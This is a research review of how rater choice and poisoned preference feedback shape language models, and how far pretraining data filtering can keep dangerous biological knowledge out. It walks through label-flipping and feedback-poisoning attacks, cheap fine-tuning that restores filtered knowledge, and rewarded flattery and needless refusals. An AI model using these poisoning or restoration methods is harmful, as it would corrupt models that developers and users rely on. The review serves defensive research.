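The simplest remedy is to recruit raters more widely. In one version, members of the public propose and debate principles, which an AI model then applies when it rates outputs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that a model trained with this method, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as mathematics. This is encouraging, though the outcome depended on both the public's principles and how the AI rater applied them.

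Recruiting a wider range of raters cannot help if they must choose between the same bad replies. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited an Anthropic dataset that developers have used to train more than 200 models. Raters, who were given no definition of harm, tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then chose the less harmful of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the chosen replies. Only 11.8% were good refusals or explanations, 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative.

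In the raters' prompts, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the part of the data about harm, while "American" and "old" appeared more often in the part about helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on this data can make models more needlessly cautious about some groups than others. A developer therefore has to check both who the raters are and which subjects they see.

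Another approach is to keep disagreement in the data and train a model whose answers vary as people's do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have attempted this. One earlier method trains a separate language model for each community and combines their answers according to the communities' sizes. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) adds that the method ignores disagreement within communities.

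Demographic information predicts individual values only moderately well. *DVMap* (2026) trained a model to predict people's World Values Survey answers from their demographic details, using only respondents whose values matched those of others with the same details. Even so, the model was right only 48.6% of the time on new demographic combinations, compared with 45.1% for a much larger general model. A rater pool that matches the population in age, sex and income may still miss much of the disagreement the developer wanted to capture.

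Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group, or give more weight to groups that a shared model serves badly. In the earlier example, a reward model trained only on the 10% would always score their preferred output highest, however strongly the other 90% disliked it. Separate models are useful if a group speaks a different dialect or has different standards of politeness. But each model learns from fewer ratings, and someone still has to decide which groups count and what to do when their preferences conflict. Coyne suggests dividing the work by type of question instead, so that experts judge facts, a representative sample judges offensiveness and the developer decides on style.

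Neither arrangement alone solves the problem of flattery. A reward model that accurately represents the preferences of people who want encouragement to gamble would reward that encouragement, and Williams and colleagues expect that tailoring models to individual users would make targeted manipulation worse. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. They did not test that exact penalty, and it requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

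## What malicious raters can and cannot install

The raters discussed so far mostly rewarded answers they liked, even when their taste was harmful. A malicious rater votes to change what other people get from the model, and may approve an answer they know to be false. These groups overlap. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard RLHF can give raters who care about the final model a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, someone who mildly prefers cautious answers can shift the model further toward caution by approving every cautious answer, including the useless ones. A dishonest rater's influence depends mostly on how much of each training example they control.

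### Votes, prompts and whole examples

A preference-training example has a prompt, one or two answers and a verdict. A dishonest contractor usually controls only the verdict, because the developer chooses the prompts and the model writes the answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most realistic threat, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also treats it as practical.

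Kusaka and colleagues calculated how few verdicts an attacker would have to reverse to reach a chosen result. In their idealised analysis, reversed verdicts can make a model's existing outputs more or less common but can't add new ones. In their experiments, they reversed 5% of the verdicts to favour long answers. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, this made Llama 2 13B's answers about 2.6 times as long as training on the unaltered verdicts did, though with a wide margin of error. When they chose the verdicts more carefully, they needed a fifth fewer reversals and the answers were still about 2.3 times as long.

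Length is a good target for this attacker because it meets all three conditions for reaching new content: some answers in any dataset are longer than others, the attacker can see which, and the prompts are ordinary, so what the model learns carries over to ordinary use. But the attacker cannot use votes to promote a particular false claim if none of the answers contains it or anything close to it.

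A chatbot user who rates answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also controls the prompt. They can't write the model's answer, but they can ask the model to repeat a sentence, and it will repeat most sentences that look harmless. The last condition is then the difficult one to meet, because the model may learn to give the answer only when the prompt supplies it.

Someone who contributes to a public dataset may be able to write whole examples, including the answers, so they aren't limited to what the model can already produce. They can also attach their content to the questions that later users will ask. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instilled traits such as overconfidence and avoidance of conflict in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting 5% of the written answers and 5% of the preference pairs used to train it. They changed the written answers as well as the pairs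 because the model did not show some of the traits beforehand. They warn that if a trait is too improbable before preference training, that training can hardly instil it without damaging the model in other ways.

Even whole examples may teach a model a preference without much effect on what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the pairs used for DPO were hostile. Training raised the share of those pairs in which the hostile answer had the higher probability from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for another. Yet both models showed the hostile behaviour on new prompts only to a limited extent. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains the relative preference between two answers, not the likelihood of either. If a hostile answer has a probability of one in a million and training lowers the other answer's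 to one in ten million, the model prefers the hostile answer but will still almost never write it.

Image models are vulnerable too. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used hostile preference pairs to steer two versions of Stable Diffusion towards concepts the attacker chose, with success rates of up to 96.88%.

### False facts from an ordinary user

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a chatbot user could achieve with only prompts and ratings. They mainly used Zephyr, a small open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. The main training sets had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were hostile and the rest ordinary feedback. Each hostile prompt supplied two answers, one harmless and one false or harmful, and let the model give either. The simulated user approved the false or harmful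 one. The training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between answers.

Hillel and colleagues argue that a hostile example works best if the prompt resembles the questions later users will ask and the model gives the wanted answer fairly often, but not always. If the model always gave it, approval would have nothing to strengthen. Getting the wanted answer was easy. Qwen gave it 47% of the time, Zephyr 68%, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, which the researchers prompted but did not train, 43%.

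They then tested the trained models with ordinary questions that did not dictate an answer. Multiple-choice questions offered a harmful answer and a harmless one. For open questions, another AI model judged whether the reply contained the harmful content, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The table shows how often the models gave the harmful answer after training on 2,000 examples.

| Harmful content | What the attacker controlled | Multiple choice | Open questions |
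|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51% or 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |
| False facts | Whole examples | 97% | 93% |

Before training, the model chose the false claims about the animal 5% of the time. The higher figure of 65% comes from hostile prompts that also included the ordinary question, which probably helped the model connect the two. Random guessing between two answers would pick the false claim half the time, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the false claims but had not learned to favour them.

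The attack failed when the researchers asked the model open questions about the animal. They tried sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them hostile, and even 2,000 hostile examples had no effect on the open answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false claims appeared in 16% of open answers, but no user could count on supplying half of a developer's feedback.

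DPO gave much weaker results than KTO. With 10% hostile pairs, the model chose the false claims about the animal 11% of the time and repeated them in 5% of open answers. Although Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main result, 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO result suggests that the vulnerability isn't specific to KTO, but its size evidently depends on the training method.

### Known habits and new facts

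The same amount of hostile feedback that left open answers about the animal unchanged led to the insecure code appearing in 60% of open answers. The code skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website, a common shortcut among programmers that was presumably in the model's training data. Hillel and colleagues conclude that it is harder to introduce a new concept that contradicts a model's existing knowledge than to shift the model toward another behaviour it has already learned.

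The exponential tilt gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Suppose a model takes the insecure shortcut in 5% of its programs, but would make a particular claim about an unknown animal in only one answer out of a million. Raising both rates to 60% would multiply the odds of the shortcut by 28.5 and the odds of the claim by 1.5 million. In ideal RLHF at β = 0.1, that requires a reward advantage of 0.33 for the shortcut and 1.42 for the claim, more than four times as much. These starting rates are made up, and the two tasks differ in other ways, such as length, since the shortcut is one short setting in a program and the claim is a whole sentence.

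The financial news falls in between. It concerned real companies and institutions, and the model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time before training. After training, it chose them much more often in multiple choice, but like the claims about the animal, they did not appear in open answers at this scale. Prior knowledge of a company is apparently not enough if the model has no tendency to produce the headline.

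Multiple choice is an easier test for the attacker because the question contains the false claim, as the hostile prompts did. The model had learned to pick the claim when someone offered it, which is different from recalling it when someone asks what the animal is. The attack failed the third condition here, at least until half of the training data was hostile.

The model was capable of learning the claims. After training on 200 whole examples that gave the false answer to a plain question, it repeated the false facts in 93% of open answers. The feedback was favourable in both cases, and the number of hostile examples was the same. The main difference was whether the model saw the claim as the answer to an ordinary question or as one of two sentences it had been offered.

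In both cases, the attacker made up the animal and typed the claims into the prompts, and the votes only selected them. Conveying the claims through votes alone would have been very slow, because a thumbs-up carries at most one bit. Once the prompt supplied a claim, one bit was enough to choose it over the alternative.

### The number and the share of hostile ratings

Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share. Developers have often assumed instead that a few hostile ratings have little effect among many honest ones. The researchers attribute the result to the hostile examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while the ordinary feedback is mostly about other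 things and does little to counter them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in training on text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. About 250 hostile documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to a particular cue, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of hostile examples also mattered most when they trained finished chatbots on written examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One of those chatbots was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI let customers train further. But the attacker in these experiments wrote whole examples, and the training didn't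 use ratings.

Neither study shows that 100 votes can beat 10,000 on the same question. The ordinary feedback in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general collection of conversations, so the attacker probably cast nearly all the votes on those headlines. The pooled-vote calculation implies that a small group can dominate a subject that everyone else ignores, but loses if the others see the same answers and consistently reject them. The share of hostile votes on the subject may therefore matter a great deal even when their share of the whole dataset doesn't.

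Experiments in which honest and hostile votes compete directly fit this reading. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed randomly chosen verdicts in a large preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers required reversing 16% of the verdicts for a small model and 33% for a larger one. An attacker who can reverse only a few verdicts at random would therefore accomplish little. Targeted reversals can have a larger effect, as the experiments with longer answers showed.

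More honest data can help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open models on examples that all shared a cue and hinted at an unusual trait, such as the manner of a 19th-century writer. With 600 such examples alone, the models seldom showed the trait. After the researchers added 20,000 similar examples without the cue or the trait, the models showed it in more than 70% of their answers to prompts containing the cue. The clean examples apparently let the models learn that the trait went with the cue rather than the task. Unrelated data did not have this effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of hostile examples. The study used written examples instead of ratings, so it is unknown whether honest votes could have the same effect. It also cites an earlier RLHF experiment in which hostile data failed to install a hidden cue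 when it made up less than about 5% of the preferences. Larger and more varied experiments on ratings are needed before anyone can tell developers what number or share of hostile ratings is safe.

### Defences for feedback data

The most direct defence against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* is to discard feedback on prompts that dictate the answer. Hillel and colleagues did not test this or any other defence. The filter would remove some honest feedback, since people often ask a chatbot to translate, correct or repeat a given text, but a developer could probably do without it. Attackers would look for less obvious ways to suggest an answer, and the filter would miss some of them. If the filter worked well, a hostile user would be in much the same position as the dishonest contractor, who can only vote on what the model produces by itself. That would rule out most invented facts, but the user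 could still wait for the model to produce insecure code and then approve it.

Developers can also limit how many ratings each user contributes. With a limit of ten per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 hostile examples. This makes an attack harder, though perhaps not by much if accounts are free.

Judging users by their record has had more testing. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels that users had supplied. When half of the simulated users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing users whose labels often looked wrong, and then the remaining suspicious labels, brought the error rate down to 12%. But when attackers submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe,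 the method raised the error rate to 28%, from 21% with no defence. Evidently, an attacker who mislabels consistently can look more trustworthy than an honest user who makes mistakes. Judging users also helped to detect bad messages in real conversations with a public chatbot, but Ju and colleagues did not test it on RLHF.

Checks on agreement between raters have two weaknesses. They require several people to judge the same answer, but a chatbot user usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen. Honest raters also disagree a lot. Wu reports that the researchers who built one widely used dataset agreed with their own raters only 63% of the time, so a hostile vote on a close call looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Hostile votes on close calls also do the most damage. When Wu reversed 30% of the verdicts, the reward model lost almost everything it had learned if those were the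 closest calls, but much less if they were the clearest cases.

Asking raters to review their own verdicts may not catch tampering either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is also a poor way to detect tampering, since reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the damage, but they needed several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

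Another approach tries to limit the harm from hostile verdicts without identifying them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much reversing each verdict could change the model, and remove the comparisons with the largest possible effect or give them less weight. They prove a limit on how far the remaining hostile verdicts can move the model. But the developer must supply an upper bound on the number of reversals, and removing influential comparisons distorts training when nobody has attacked. The proof covers only a simplified kind of model, and the experiments on other models are small. The method doesn't protect against someone who writes prompts or answers.

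A developer can also inspect feedback before training on it to see what it would teach. Bhalla and colleagues use a model's internal features to find what distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so that people can decide which differences the model should learn. In their tests with deliberately altered data, several ways of suppressing an unwanted trait substantially reduced it. Filtering out the offending words was less reliable for diffuse traits. This approach seems promising against a broad change in a model's manner, but a hundred examples about one false headline may be too few to stand out in a large dataset. Clarke and colleagues warn that training on a suspicious batch alone can fail to reveal its harm, because the batch may do damage only in combination with clean data.

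Audits after training test the model itself, but the auditor has to know what to ask. In *LLM Hypnosis*, scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check would have found nothing. An auditor who asked open-ended questions about the invented animal would also have missed the effect at the usual scale, because it appeared only in multiple-choice questions. Auditors should also test the finished model, because *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that tampering at two stages of training could succeed even when each part looked harmless on its own.

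How much of this applies to commercial chatbots is unclear. Almost all the models tested were open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. A larger model may be harder to teach a false claim because it has already learned more that contradicts the claim, or it may need fewer examples to learn it. Companies do train on clicks from ordinary users, as OpenAI did for the update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but outsiders don't know how they filter or weight those clicks.

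## What this means for safety by filtering training data

In the experiments with hostile feedback, a dishonest user could make insecure code more common but could not, at a realistic scale, get a small chatbot to volunteer false claims about an invented animal. Developers who filter training data hope that dangerous knowledge will behave like the claims about the animal. If the model has never met it, ratings should have little to work on. The argument for filtering has three premises:

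- Developers can find the dangerous material and remove it.
- A model that never saw the material cannot produce it.
- Later training will not restore it.

Each premise holds for some kinds of content and fails for others.

### Finding the dangerous material

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images before training DALL·E 2, the image generator it announced in 2022. Staff trained classifiers on a few hundred examples, then had people label the pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They chose to discard good pictures rather than keep bad ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

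To check the result, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on filtered pictures and one on unfiltered. The filtered version's pictures were generally less explicit, but it also drew fewer women. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexualised pictures more often. OpenAI largely corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filters had removed most often. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, for example, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. Afterwards, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. For the next version, according to OpenAI's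 *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the same bias.

Dangerous text is probably harder to recognise than a violent picture, since much of it looks like ordinary science. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model with written instructions did best. But when they used it as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on questions about harmful knowledge. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

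The smaller classifier worked better by itself. It reduced the model's accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so it is hard to say how the filter would affect a more capable one.

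In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a cruder filter, accepting that it would remove too much. Their strictest version discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from papers on risky biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set and about 9% in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

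Removing whole documents is imprecise, because one dangerous sentence may appear in a harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The more effective of their two methods replaced each token that a classifier had marked as medical with a blank. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

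Filtering tokens depends heavily on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few more errors, the filter became much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text made up for some of the errors but somewhat reduced the models' general ability. A model can also learn a surprising amount from the little text that a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in documents that were otherwise in English.

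Rathi and Radford's filters worked better on larger models, so a perfect filter may be unnecessary. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Their classifier also looked for text about medicine, so it could miss text on other subjects that makes a model better at medicine, as a statistics textbook might.

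Outsiders know little about what companies filter. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large developers "incredibly secretive" about their filtering. Filtering practices also vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, followed by safety training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

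### What a filtered model can still produce

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did about as well as chance.

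The same models had not learned the facts, but they could read, so they did well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch such a passage itself. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, concludes that changes to training alone can provide only limited guarantees.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage with a search tool could read it without the model. This is a good reply for a fact that a layperson can understand, but a weaker one for a technical paper that the user needs a model to explain. They also found that a second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, stopped the model from using the passage. But every combination of safeguards they tried failed when the model was both trained further on the subject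 and given a passage containing the answer. Rathi and Radford's reply is that a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason about it at length, which gives automatic monitors more text in which to notice the problem.

A filtered model may also reconstruct content from what remains, as small image models do when they draw an unseen combination of shape and colour. How much it can reconstruct depends on the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Removing only some families of viruses mostly affected predictions for those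 families. Protein models therefore need examples from a viral family to predict its proteins well, and examples from related families help rather little.

### Restoring the content with more training

Most tests of the last premise involve fine-tuning a finished model, or training it further, on text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not bring back the knowledge removed by filtering.

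Ten thousand steps are inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing. In their experiments, training on the removed viral sequences restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. They also recovered some of it without any of the removed sequences. After they trained the filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, its average score for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model that received this extra training still scored higher.

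O'Brien and colleagues reply that getting the data may be a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. Their collection of biology documents and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for knowledge held by a few experts, but it does not apply to viral proteins, since most of their sequences are public.

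The newest approach makes the filtered subject harder to relearn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adjusted the model to predict some of the removed documents slightly worse. With filtering alone, a model with a billion parameters matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the length of a short book. With the added suppression, it needed 2.1 million, about twenty times as many. For the smallest model, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed, so the method may become more useful as models get larger. Still, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in the billion-parameter model's original training.

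These figures don't necessarily contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different abilities. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and a model can probably achieve much of that by learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. The filters, subjects and model sizes also differed.

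Fine-tuning on removed text is a harsher test of filtering than ratings are, because it trains the model on the material that the filter took out. Roughly, if each token carries about four bits that the model could not have predicted, a short book of 100,000 tokens carries 400,000 bits. Raters would need at least 400,000 comparisons to convey as much, since each comparison conveys at most one bit. Ratings can still bring out what the model has already learned, but raters who only vote are a very poor substitute for the removed text.

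OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), comes closest to testing a filtered model against hostile rewards. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to make the larger model as capable as they could in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity. On average, it still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach that level in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

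Biology scores rose considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer, while cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The altered model did at most slightly better on the biology tests than other open-weight models.

It is unclear how much the filter helped. Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss, so they compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the amount of biology data. They found no clear effect of the halving. They also note that restoring the filtered documents might add more than further reinforcement learning did. That fits the rest of the evidence, in which rewards are better at developing what a model already has than at supplying facts it lacks. The conclusion about risk applies to a model from August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the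 "High" level.

### Four kinds of content

The three conditions for reaching new content also determine whether raters could undo a filter. None of these filtering studies tried to restore the removed content with human ratings, so the last column of the table separates tested claims from inferred ones.

| Content | Can the filtered model produce it? | Can raters recognise it? | Does it carry over? | Tested or inferred |
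|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of permitted parts | Often | Usually at a glance | Probably | Recombination tested in small models; the effect of ratings after filtering inferred |
| Dispositions | Almost always | Yes, and they may reward it without meaning to | Often | Weak filters and strong effects of ratings tested separately; the two together inferred |
| Specific facts | Only by a lucky guess | Only if they know or can check | Poorly, if the prompt supplied the fact | Votes on invented facts tested; votes on filtered facts inferred |
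| Skills whose success can be checked | If some attempts succeed or partial steps earn credit | Yes | To similar problems | Rewards tested on new skills and on gpt-oss; human raters inferred |

Filtering will probably be least effective against combinations and dispositions. Deleting every example of a combination leaves its parts in the training data, and the experiments with simple shapes showed that a model may combine them on its own. Raters would then only have to make such outputs more common.

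The reliable way to prevent a model from combining two concepts is to keep one of them out of the training data, but the model then also loses every harmless use of that concept. Child-safety guidance already follows this logic. *Generative AI principles*, published by the child-safety organisation Thorn and adopted by several AI companies, warns that a model can produce abusive images by combining concepts it learned separately. Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress* says that removing abusive material from training data is therefore not enough. Thorn advises developers to keep content depicting children separate from adult sexual content in their training datasets, in video and audio as well as images.

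Dispositions are hard to filter out for a different reason. A model needs no special information to be rude or flattering, and almost any large body of text contains traces of both. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. Two earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for tendencies a model can show without such knowledge. This hypothesis fits their results and the earlier ones.

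The exponential tilt shows how little a filter may achieve here. If filtering divides the odds of a behaviour by F, ideal RLHF can undo the cut with an extra reward advantage of

β · log F

If a filter makes flattery ten times rarer, an extra reward advantage of 0.23 restores its original frequency at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters provide that advantage if they prefer the flattering answer 56% of the time. If flattery falls from 5% of answers to about 0.5%, it still appears about 500 times in 100,000 samples, so raters will see many examples.

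For a specific fact, the same formula is much less favourable to the raters. If filtering makes the correct answer a million times rarer, the extra advantage must be 1.38, which means raters must prefer the right answer 80% of the time. Raters who know the fact can easily do this, provided the right answer appears among the samples. Raters who don't know it give the right answer no advantage, so no setting of β will help. They may even prefer the wrong answer if it sounds more confident. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes wrote fluent medical advice that was completely false, and a lay rater might well approve it.

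This is why filtering should hold best for facts that raters neither know nor can verify. Raters who don't know a fact can still help recover it if they can test the model's guesses. Suppose a developer has removed a potter's secret glaze recipe from the data. Raters who have never seen the recipe but own a kiln could try the model's suggestions and report which ones came closer, recovering the recipe in steps. The obstacle would be the cost and danger of the tests. The model can also infer some facts from others in the remaining data before anyone rates its outputs.

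The experiment with the invented animal only partly supports this view, because it used small models and the attacker had typed the claims into the prompts. The same model easily learned false facts from whole examples, so filtering protects against raters who can only choose between outputs but does very little against raters who can write examples.

Skills whose success can be checked fall in between. A program can reward a solution just by checking that it works, and such rewards have led small models to shortcuts that their training data lacked. A filter that removes text about a skill will also probably leave text about many of its steps, such as ordinary programming. These points suggest that filtering should be weak against such skills, but the hostile training of gpt-oss barely improved its results in cybersecurity, where success is easy to check. Wallace and colleagues attribute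 most of its failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which the model's earlier training had already targeted. A reliable reward is evidently not enough if the model seldom gets far enough to receive it. More capable models will succeed more often, so this protection may not last.

### Choosing raters and checking their effect

A developer who relies on filtering should decide who may rate answers on the filtered subjects. Expert raters are an improvement for most questions, but on these subjects the model could learn from their votes what the filter removed. An expert in dangerous biology who marks the more accurate of two answers is supplying information that a lay rater could not. Developers can still employ such experts to judge whether the model declined properly, but they should keep accuracy on these subjects out of the reward. They should also not train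 on answers that raters have rewritten, at least until someone has checked them. Clicks from the public are less likely to contain expert knowledge but more likely to come from someone hostile, so excluding them on these subjects would be sensible too.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The type of filter therefore affects what raters can teach a model afterwards.

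Developers should also test the model on the same questions before and after preference training. Testing only the finished model cannot show whether a dangerous ability survived filtering or returned during preference training. Developers need a better classifier if the filter missed it, but they need to find the ratings responsible if preference training restored it.

The comparison needs many attempts per question. If a model fails N times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the 95% confidence level. After a thousand failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, and preference training that draws 100,000 samples on such questions could then contain 300 successes to reward. The tests should cover single steps as well as complete answers, since raters can build on a step. They should also include questions accompanied by a relevant passage, and open questions, because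 a model may recognise an answer that it would never volunteer. For dispositions, the developer can count how often a behaviour occurs before and after training, as Juzek and Ward did with overused words. Ideally, the developer would also compare the model with an unfiltered one, but training one is expensive, and few developers outside the filtering studies are likely to do it.

These measures work only while the developer controls the training. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can choose new raters, write new examples or replace the raters with a program, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, points out that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. Filtering is more useful for open-weight models than most alternatives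 because at least part of its effect survives release. Given the results on cheap fine-tuning, though, filtering should not be the only reason for releasing a model.

An open-weight model therefore needs its own assessment before release, in which testers act as the worst rater pool the developer can imagine, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testers should also try putting the removed text back, which OpenAI's study did not do. A company that keeps its weights private has more options. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.
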